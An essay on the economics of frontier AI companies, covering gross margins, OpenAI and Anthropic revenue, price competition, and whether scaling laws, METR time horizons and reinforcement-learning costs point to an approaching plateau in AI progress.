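Investors have also changed their minds. In *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?* (2025), Smith took the modest valuations of AI companies as a sign that investors expected competition to limit profits. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were then worth less than $1 trillion combined. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed.

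### What a single model earns

Dario Amodei argues that AI companies look less profitable than they are because their accounts mix one model's income with the next model's costs. If a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion the following year, it pays for itself. But if the company spends $10 billion training the next model in the year it receives that $2 billion, it reports a loss of $8 billion. Dubach points out that the argument holds only if every model earns about twice its training cost and customers will pay enough extra for each better one.

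In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They had no accounts for GPT-5 alone, so they estimated the finances of everything OpenAI sold in those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion and serving users cost $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, or a margin of about 30%. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the $2 billion.

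OpenAI also spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5 came out. The model therefore failed Amodei's test, even before other running costs. The calculation is:

**profit = months on sale × monthly revenue × gross margin − development cost**

The table starts from their figures (four months, $1.5 billion a month, a margin of 30% and $5 billion in research costs) and shows what would have had to be different.

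| Case | Gross profit | After research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as estimated | $1.8bn | −$3.2bn |
| On sale for eight months | $3.6bn | −$1.4bn |
| Gross margin of 60% | $3.6bn | −$1.4bn |
| Both of these | $7.2bn | +$2.2bn |
| Three times the revenue | $5.4bn | +$0.4bn |

The research cost is the least reliable figure. Sevilla and colleagues chose the four-month period for illustration, and it leaves out work on earlier models that GPT-5 built on. But some of the $5 billion will also have helped later models, so the true cost could be higher or lower.

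Competition affects every term except perhaps the last. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months. The gap between rival releases was even shorter in autumn 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' general index at 40% of the cost per task. Anthropic answered 19 days later with Opus 5.5, which matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of its token price, according to 虎嗅网.

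Keeping up with rivals is also expensive. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at public prices, 62% more than in September.

### How large are the gross margins?

Published estimates of margins vary widely, partly because they treat the cost of free users differently. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying customers in 2025, which left a margin of 66% on its $13.1 billion revenue. It spent about the same amount serving free users, and including that cost cuts the margin to 33%.

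Anthropic has few such costs, but its margin is still uncertain. According to Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt*, it spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2024, a gross margin of −94%. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. That now looks too low, because the prospectus showed that all computing, including for research, took only 48% of revenue that quarter.

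*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the margin is more than 70% at the price of Claude Opus 4.7. Kahn's reported serving costs for the first half of 2026 imply a margin of 85%. Anthropic's margin on paying customers is therefore probably between 52% and 85%, much higher than OpenAI's overall margin in 2025.

Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from 67 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term rentals, though competition may have played a smaller part. If Anthropic had sold the same volume without the $600 million of price cuts and discounts, its adjusted operating margin would have been about 18% instead of 15%.

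That 15% is what remains after research and training costs, but before share-based pay. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin for the same quarter was −109%, up from −150%, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026), which means it spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. So far, the leading company has remained profitable despite rivalry, while OpenAI, in second place, is losing money.

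### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, and in October the company reportedly expected annualized revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. But annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, about 20% below plan. Both consumers and businesses increased their spending less than OpenAI had expected, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026).

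The insiders who described the shortfall blamed much of it on GPT-6.2. One early tester wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Opus 5.5 for programming. GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter in the week to December 3, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release.

GPT-6.2 came out on November 17, so it can't explain why sales were flat in October. Competitors' releases fit the timing better. Opus 5.5 accounted for as much as 33.4% of OpenRouter spending in its fourth week, and on October 13 Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's token prices. OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September for safety research, and that the pause weakened its competitive position.

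Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October while OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion. Their combined run rate grew by about 8% in a month, which suggests that the industry was still growing and that Anthropic was not just taking revenue from others. OpenAI's existing customers did not leave in large numbers, or its sales would have dropped, but new spending went to its competitors.

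Mowshowitz says Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI a few months earlier, in the third quarter, because many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while GPT-6 Astra impressed them. According to Sacra, many companies use both suppliers and move work between them after each release.

OpenAI's stall is therefore better evidence that market shares are unstable than that the market is shrinking. The wider market could still have slowed in November, since Anthropic has published no figures for that month and spending by Ramp's customers had almost stopped growing in October.

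### Competitors that can afford to give AI away

DeLong (2025), in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, considers the airline outcome the most likely of Smith's three. He adds that Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft have profits from other businesses to defend. If ChatGPT threatened to replace search engines or office software, they would give away good-enough substitutes, as Microsoft did with its web browser in the 1990s to defeat Netscape.

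Google is the best placed to do this. It designs its own AI chips, which can lower the cost of running its models, and it can put Gemini into its search engine, office software, Android phones and Chrome browser. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. Google can also accept low profits on AI for years if that keeps people using its search engine.

The browser comparison is imperfect, however, because every AI answer uses computing, while another copy of a browser costs almost nothing. At OpenAI's 2025 costs, a free chatbot user costs perhaps $5 a year, which Google can easily afford. It would be much harder to offer free service to a programmer whose agents use $1,000 of computing a month. Free products are therefore a bigger threat to ChatGPT subscriptions than to Anthropic's metered sales.

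Google also has reasons not to ruin Anthropic. It owns shares in the company and earns money by supplying it with computing.

### Flat fees and advertising

Competition for consumers makes it hard to charge heavy users what they cost. MoviePass, a cinema subscription, is a well-known warning. It charged $9.95 a month but bought tickets at full price and typically spent more than $9.95 on each customer, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains, so adding more such customers increased its losses.

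The heaviest users of AI subscriptions can be unprofitable. Among business customers who use Claude Code, the top 5% spend up to about $1,500 a month each. If someone did $1,500 worth of work in a month on a $200 subscription, and serving it cost Anthropic 30% of the metered price, Anthropic would spend $450 and lose $250. Lighter users may offset this loss, and usage limits cap it.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says AI use is still partly subsidised and predicts that pressure from shareholders will push prices up. Rolfes, in the Morningstar interview, expects metered charges to replace subscriptions. The first company to tighten its usage limits may lose heavy users to a competitor. Losing them could help its profits, unless they also choose the tools their employers buy.

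OpenAI has more to lose here, with over 100 million paying ChatGPT users and far more free users. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that advertising could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users. The latest annualized advertising revenue, $3 billion, is only 6% of OpenAI's total revenue. It would still cover most of what free users cost in 2025, although that cost has probably grown and the $3 billion figure is inflated because it is based on Cyber Monday.

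### Why profits might survive

Sevilla and colleagues point out that a market with few sellers can be very profitable because customers have few alternatives. The companies can also specialise. Anthropic is strongest in programming and business use and OpenAI in consumer chat, so a price cut by one doesn't always force the other to cut its own prices.

Business customers may also switch less readily than the two lines of code suggest. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, so its customers of a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because a customer can increase its spending with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ordinary software companies typically keep 20% to 30% of revenue as operating profit because it is impractical for customers to leave, according to *Unit economics vs the singularity*. AI companies have not yet shown that they can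 keep customers through a bad year.

Weaker companies could also leave, letting the survivors raise prices, but this would take a long time. OpenAI held about $130 billion at the end of September, enough for roughly three years at the rate it expects to spend cash in 2026 and 2027. Google has no need to leave, and Amazon is still releasing new models, most recently Ergo in December. Bankruptcy wouldn't remove much capacity, since a buyer could take over the failed company's machines, as airlines do with a bankrupt carrier's planes.

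### Lost profits or lost revenue?

Margins are quite likely to fall. At third-quarter volumes and costs, a further price cut of about 15% would wipe out Anthropic's adjusted operating profit. Cheaper long-term computing should give it more room to cut prices, but competitors will have lower costs too. Shareholders could lose heavily even if sales kept growing. PitchBook calculated that if Anthropic's gross margin fell below 35%, its fair value would be 70% to 81% lower.

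Rivalry is much less likely to make revenue collapse than to remove profits. When a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, the money stays within the frontier group, so rivalry can reduce the group's total revenue only by lowering prices. Companies are unlikely to sell for long below the cost of serving their customers. If that cost is a third of the current price, as it was for OpenAI's paying customers in 2025, a price war could cut prices by two thirds before they reached cost. Sales volume would then have to grow by half over two years to keep revenue at half its old level or higher.

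If serving costs also halved, prices could fall to a sixth of today's, and volume would have to triple. That would be hard in most industries, but token volume on Vercel's gateway grew about two and a half times between April and July 2026.

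## Is AI progress close to an architectural limit?

Frontier companies can charge more than open-weight developers only while their models keep getting better. An architectural plateau would be a lasting halt in useful gains that occurs because more computing, data and research no longer improve the current kind of model. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, neural networks that produce text by predicting one token at a time. Developers first pre-train them to predict an enormous amount of existing text, then train them further, mainly with reinforcement learning.

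Progress can also slow for reasons unrelated to the architecture, such as a chip shortage or a company's decision to wait. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks because it was worried about AI improving itself. Test scores also flatten once models can solve nearly every question, even if they are still improving.

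### What ten times the computation buys

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses. It became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built with it:

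$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect predictor because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the reducible error.

Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. If a developer divides its computation *C* between parameters and data in the best way, the reducible error falls in proportion to

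$$C^{-\frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28}} = C^{-0.154}$$

Ten times the computation cuts the reducible error by about 30% (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70). Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the computation.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. With ten times the computation, a developer could train a model of 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens and get a loss of 1.86. The next tenfold increase would lower the loss by only another 0.05.

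The curve flattens but never stops falling, so the formula contains no plateau. In practice, a developer would reach a plateau if the next step cost more than it was worth. The constants reflect the data and training methods of 2022, and better data and methods can lower the loss without extra computation. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found errors in the original fit, and its corrected constants give a reduction of 34% instead of 30%.

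### Does lower error mean better work?

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. A model can predict 999 tokens of a calculation well and get one digit wrong, which makes the answer useless. Small improvements in accuracy can also have large effects on long tasks. If a model's success rate on each step of a 100-step job rises from 99% to 99.5%, and it can't correct its mistakes, its chance of finishing the job rises from 37% to 61%.

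OpenAI's models show how far loss and ability can diverge. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI gave o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning, and Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not reflect this training. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3.

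Researchers can also make loss misleading by accident or on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to tokens that do occur.

### How METR measures progress

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete. Skilled people first do each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that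 take a person two hours, although the model usually finishes faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 20, 2026) found that AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

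The growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The new figure is about 110 days.

The time horizons are less certain than their trend. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

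Forecasters have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative. But in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her first guess, although the tasks had changed by then.

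A steady trend also can't show whether a ceiling lies ahead, because growth that will eventually level off in an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first. METR does not fit such a curve because it has seen no slowing, and tiny differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Running out of text

Under the Chinchilla law, larger models need more training data, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet.

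The leading models may be further from this limit than people assumed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly Chinchilla's ratio, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. The real share is probably higher, because developers often train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on more data than this ratio implies.

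AI companies can also train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that repeating data up to four times was nearly as good as using new data. Models can also write training text, and reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to check the results rather than more web pages. The supply of text still matters, but it has not stopped progress so far.

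### Diminishing returns from pre-training

By late 2024 many researchers thought that larger pre-training runs no longer brought much benefit, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this in early 2025. OpenAI's figures support their view for that period. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart.

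Pre-training then began to improve faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and seven times as fast afterwards, at a rate of 0.156 a year. An unreleased model has reached a loss of 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). That is 0.17 lower than o3's loss, and a drop of that size would have taken almost eight years at the old pace.

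Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The company tested the models on a small sample of its own code. It also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but that was in 2024, so it can't easily explain a bend in 2026.

Anthropic's figures make a measurement error less likely. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on December 4, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that an unreleased model from November has a much lower loss than earlier ones. The model also scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on the capability index. Since Anthropic's training runs were smaller than outsiders thought, better data and methods probably account for much of the progress. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such improvements remain, or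 how low the loss can go.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides much less information per unit of computation than pre-training. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, while in reinforcement learning an agent may work for an hour and find out only whether it succeeded.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord found from OpenAI's published charts that training a reasoning model with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised its scores about as much as letting it think 100 times longer on each question. He estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

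This inefficiency mattered little at first because companies used so little reinforcement learning. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computation for pre-training and one for reinforcement learning. Ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total by less than 1%. If the company already uses 1,000 units for each, the same tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Ord therefore expected the rapid gains to run out as reinforcement learning became a large share of the total computation.

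Greenblatt's observations from August 2025 fit this view, because companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning without very large jumps. But the slowdown Ord's argument implies has not happened. Horizons have grown faster since then, and Anthropic's models got much better with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Ord's estimate assumes methods stay as they were for o1 and o3, but a company can get more out of the same computation, for example by choosing tasks of the right difficulty or rewarding correct intermediate steps. His argument is still a good reason to doubt that more computation alone will sustain the present pace.

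### Mistakes on long tasks

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that models which generate one token after another are doomed, because each token carries some risk of a mistake and the risks add up. This is the compounding of errors that Taboga described for copied models. If every hour of work carries the same risk, a model with a time horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability

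$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Ord showed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that this simple rule fitted METR's early results fairly well. It implies that a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. A customer who needs near-certainty therefore gets much less from the model than they might expect from the headline figure.

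LeCun was right that small errors matter, but he treated the error rate as fixed. When the horizon was one hour, a model had a 50% chance of failing in each hour of work. At a horizon of 27 hours, the rule gives a chance of about 2.5% per hour. Models have learned to test and correct their work, so one wrong token no longer necessarily makes the whole task fail.

METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest that many of its failures came from a lack of particular skills, which developers can often train, rather than from random slips. On tasks close to its horizon, the model succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of them and failed in all six on another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result all six times.

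### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at a job by doing it, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use what it learns during a conversation, but that information is lost when the conversation ends unless the software around it saves notes. Critics such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this would keep models from replacing most workers, however well the models did on tests.

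METR's tests largely avoid the problem because each task comes with everything needed to do it. METR compares the models it tests to a new hire or a freelance contractor, not to somebody who knows the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that contractors given some of METR's own software jobs took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If the same ratio held for the new tasks, work that takes a contractor 27 hours would take an experienced insider only about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

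Agents now keep notes, search old files and read far more text at once than they could in 2023, and companies release new models every few weeks. These methods have reduced the effects of the weakness without removing it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decided what to work on and which results to pursue, the parts of the job that depend most on experience. Of the five proposed limits, this one has changed least since critics raised it.

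### Who predicts a limit

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. He argued that neural networks find patterns in their training data but can't reason reliably about anything unfamiliar, and that developers would need to combine them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025), the economist Servaas Storm wrote that the industry had already reached "peak GenAI" and that building more data centres would bring rapidly diminishing returns.

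LeCun's prediction is harder to judge. He thinks models need to learn how the physical world works and can't learn this from text. In January 2025 he gave the current approach another three to five years, or until sometime between 2028 and 2030.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for a report published in March 2025. 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. But AI can fall short of that goal and still improve for many years. Most respondents answered before reinforcement learning had produced its largest gains, and it is unclear whether they would have counted reinforcement learning as scaling up a current approach.

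Marcus and Storm were wrong about the timing. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof that OpenAI released in October of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. It cites the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Such results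 are hard to explain as patterns copied from old text. Marcus could fairly reply that a language model working with a proof checker is the kind of hybrid he recommended.

The most direct evidence against a plateau comes from Anthropic's internal data. METR studied the data and concluded on November 5 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research and found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

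Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress made a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace, but according to Mowshowitz, one could still argue this from the public models alone.

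### Tasks without an answer key

A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests millions of times, which makes mathematics and programming well suited to reinforcement learning. A business strategy or a choice of research topic is much harder to check, and its results may take years to appear. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

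METR's November report included some of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this is a gap in ability and not yet a plateau.

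The gap also appears in everyday research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted benchmark scores into a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on September 1. At the same success rate, OpenAI's records of its own research work gave a horizon of about 12 minutes, and Google's gave about nine minutes.

Naam's benchmark figure seems too high, since METR's 27 hours in November was for 50% success. The formula for mistakes on long tasks would make that about nine hours at 80%, which is still more than 40 times as long as 12 minutes. Some of the remaining difference may come from requests that lack the information needed to complete them. If one request in five is like this, no model can reach 80%, however short the task.

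OpenAI's agents also do much better at some kinds of work than others. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed about three quarters of the complex programming tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. Programming is supposed to be their strength, so being able to check the answer is not enough to make agents good at a task.

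### How likely is a plateau soon?

A general plateau that begins before the end of 2027 looks unlikely, with a chance of perhaps one in ten or less. Pre-training loss, capability scores and time horizons have all improved faster in 2026 than before. OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models better than the ones they sell, so the public would probably see several more months of gains even if research stalled today. The chance is not close to zero because the companies rely on a stream of new methods, and nobody can predict when good ideas will become scarce.

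A partial plateau is more likely. Models could keep improving at mathematics and well-defined programming but make little progress on work that depends on judgement or long experience with one organisation. Naam found that the horizon for OpenAI's real research work grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted, though this finding covers a short period at one company.

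Frontier AI companies would see a general plateau before anyone else. The first sign would be several unreleased models in a row that scored no better on capability tests after reinforcement learning, despite more computation and new methods. Companies can measure pre-training loss earlier, but it would have wrongly suggested a plateau between 2023 and 2025, when the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models barely changed but their capabilities improved greatly.

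For outsiders, METR's time horizon is the best early measure of a general plateau. If horizons stopped growing, after seven months the longest would be about a quarter of what the present trend predicts, and noise alone could not explain so large a gap. METR would still have to rule out a deliberate pause by the companies. A partial plateau might not show up in METR's main trend, because most of the tasks behind it have checkable answers. It would appear sooner in agents' success rates on researchers' ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have only just begun to publish those rates.

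## What would a halt in progress do to revenue?

A general plateau is unlikely, but if the best models did stop improving in early 2027, revenue might hardly change at first. Claude and ChatGPT would still do the same work, and OpenAI and Anthropic could release the better models they have been holding back. But their competitors would find it easier to catch up once the best models stopped improving.

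### From a plateau to lower prices

On ProgramBench, the test of rebuilding whole programs, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails a closed rival by 33.5 percentage points. If each failure costs a customer $50, the closed model's advantage is worth up to $16.75 per task. If a later open-weight model narrowed the gap to five points, that figure would fall to $2.50. The closed model's owner could then charge only a much smaller premium, even though the model was as good as before.

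According to *Unit economics vs the singularity*, customers can switch so easily that a company has to offer either the best model or the cheapest. If progress halted, once competitors had matched the best model, companies would compete on price until it approached the cost of inference. The essay compares this to selling electricity or oil and gas, where many large companies make a profit of about 3% of sales.

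AI prices could fall a long way before reaching that point. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses a margin of 85%, the highest of the estimates for Anthropic. At that margin, the company could cut prices by 85% before it lost money on the average request.

The largest customers would probably get lower prices first. Anthropic's five largest accounts brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Customers that spend this much can afford to test a substitute and then ask for a discount, and they have more reason to do so than someone paying $20 a month.

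Investors would probably react before most customers. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. To reach that range from October's pace, sales would have to grow by roughly 50% to 60% a year, which would be hard with falling prices and no better product. Lower valuations could then reduce revenue, because many of the heaviest users of AI are start-ups that pay for tokens with investors' money.

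### Why small budgets might catch large ones

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with small budgets will eventually build models that perform nearly as well as those of developers with large budgets, even if the large budgets keep growing. The paper compares two developers that each start by spending $1,000 on training. One spends the same amount every year, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year.

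Both benefit from better hardware, which provides 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better methods, which make each unit of computation worth 2.8 times as much. The small developer's effective computation therefore grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8), and the large one's grows 14-fold. A model's loss depends on effective computation *C* in nearly the same way as in the Chinchilla law:

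$$L = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

If *C*₀ is the computation that $1,000 buys at the start (10²⁰ operations), the gap between the two models after *t* years is

$$\Delta L = 1070\left[(3.92^t\,C_0)^{-0.155} - (14^t\,C_0)^{-0.155}\right]$$

| Year | Large developer's spending | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
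| 6 | $2.1 million | 1.94 | 1.77 | 0.17 |
| 12 | $4.3 billion | 1.77 | 1.71 | 0.06 |

The gap between the two models' losses peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because both are approaching the same floor of 1.7. In year twelve, the large developer spends 4.3 million times as much as the small one, but its model's loss is only about 3% lower.

The gap closes faster for customers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that each year, someone paying a fixed price per token can run a model effectively nine times as large as the year before, until they can run the best one available. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On one benchmark, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly caught up with the best. But when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training budgets, the gap stayed the same or widened.

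The argument depends on the assumptions that all developers share better methods, that models learn from one fixed body of text, and that a small difference in loss means a small difference in usefulness. Evidence from late 2026 weakens all three. Anthropic's own AI now speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic doesn't share everything it learns. Reinforcement learning has also made models much more capable without lowering their pre-training loss. Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their model would hold for AI trained in such ways.

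*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, examines how loss relates to usefulness. If a measure of performance has a ceiling, as a success rate does, the performance gap between large and small budgets eventually closes. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, an extremely slow rate. Time horizons grow much faster than that.

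Suppose the leader's time horizon is always four times the follower's. When the horizons are four hours and one hour, the rule for mistakes on long tasks gives success rates on a one-hour job of 84% for the leader and 50% for the follower. When the horizons reach 100 hours and 25 hours, the rates are 99% and 97%. A customer with one-hour jobs then has little reason to pay more for the leader, but a customer who wants to hand over the longest possible jobs still has a reason to.

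The leader keeps that second customer only while its horizon keeps growing, so a plateau would eventually end this advantage too. At the growth rates in the original paper, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would take 1.7 years to match a leader that had stopped improving. If hardware kept improving but methods did not, it would take 6.8 years. Distillation could shorten both times.

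### What a company saves when it stops training

A company that no longer needs to train better models can cut its largest discretionary cost. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. That spending probably includes researchers' pay, although Kahn describes all of it as computing and infrastructure. By Sacra's figures, all of Anthropic's computing in those six months, including the cost of serving customers, came to only $8.9 billion.

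The company made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion in that half-year. With no research spending, it would have made a profit of $9 billion, or 55% of revenue. It couldn't cut all of that spending, because it would still have to give its models recent information and security fixes even if they didn't get any smarter. It would also still owe rent on machines it had ordered for training.

The savings from stopping training would also come late, because one or two disappointing models could be bad luck, and a company that stopped too early could lose most of its customers. Anthropic might be among the last to stop. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus describes using AI to speed up its own research as the core of its plan, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

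### How much can existing models still sell?

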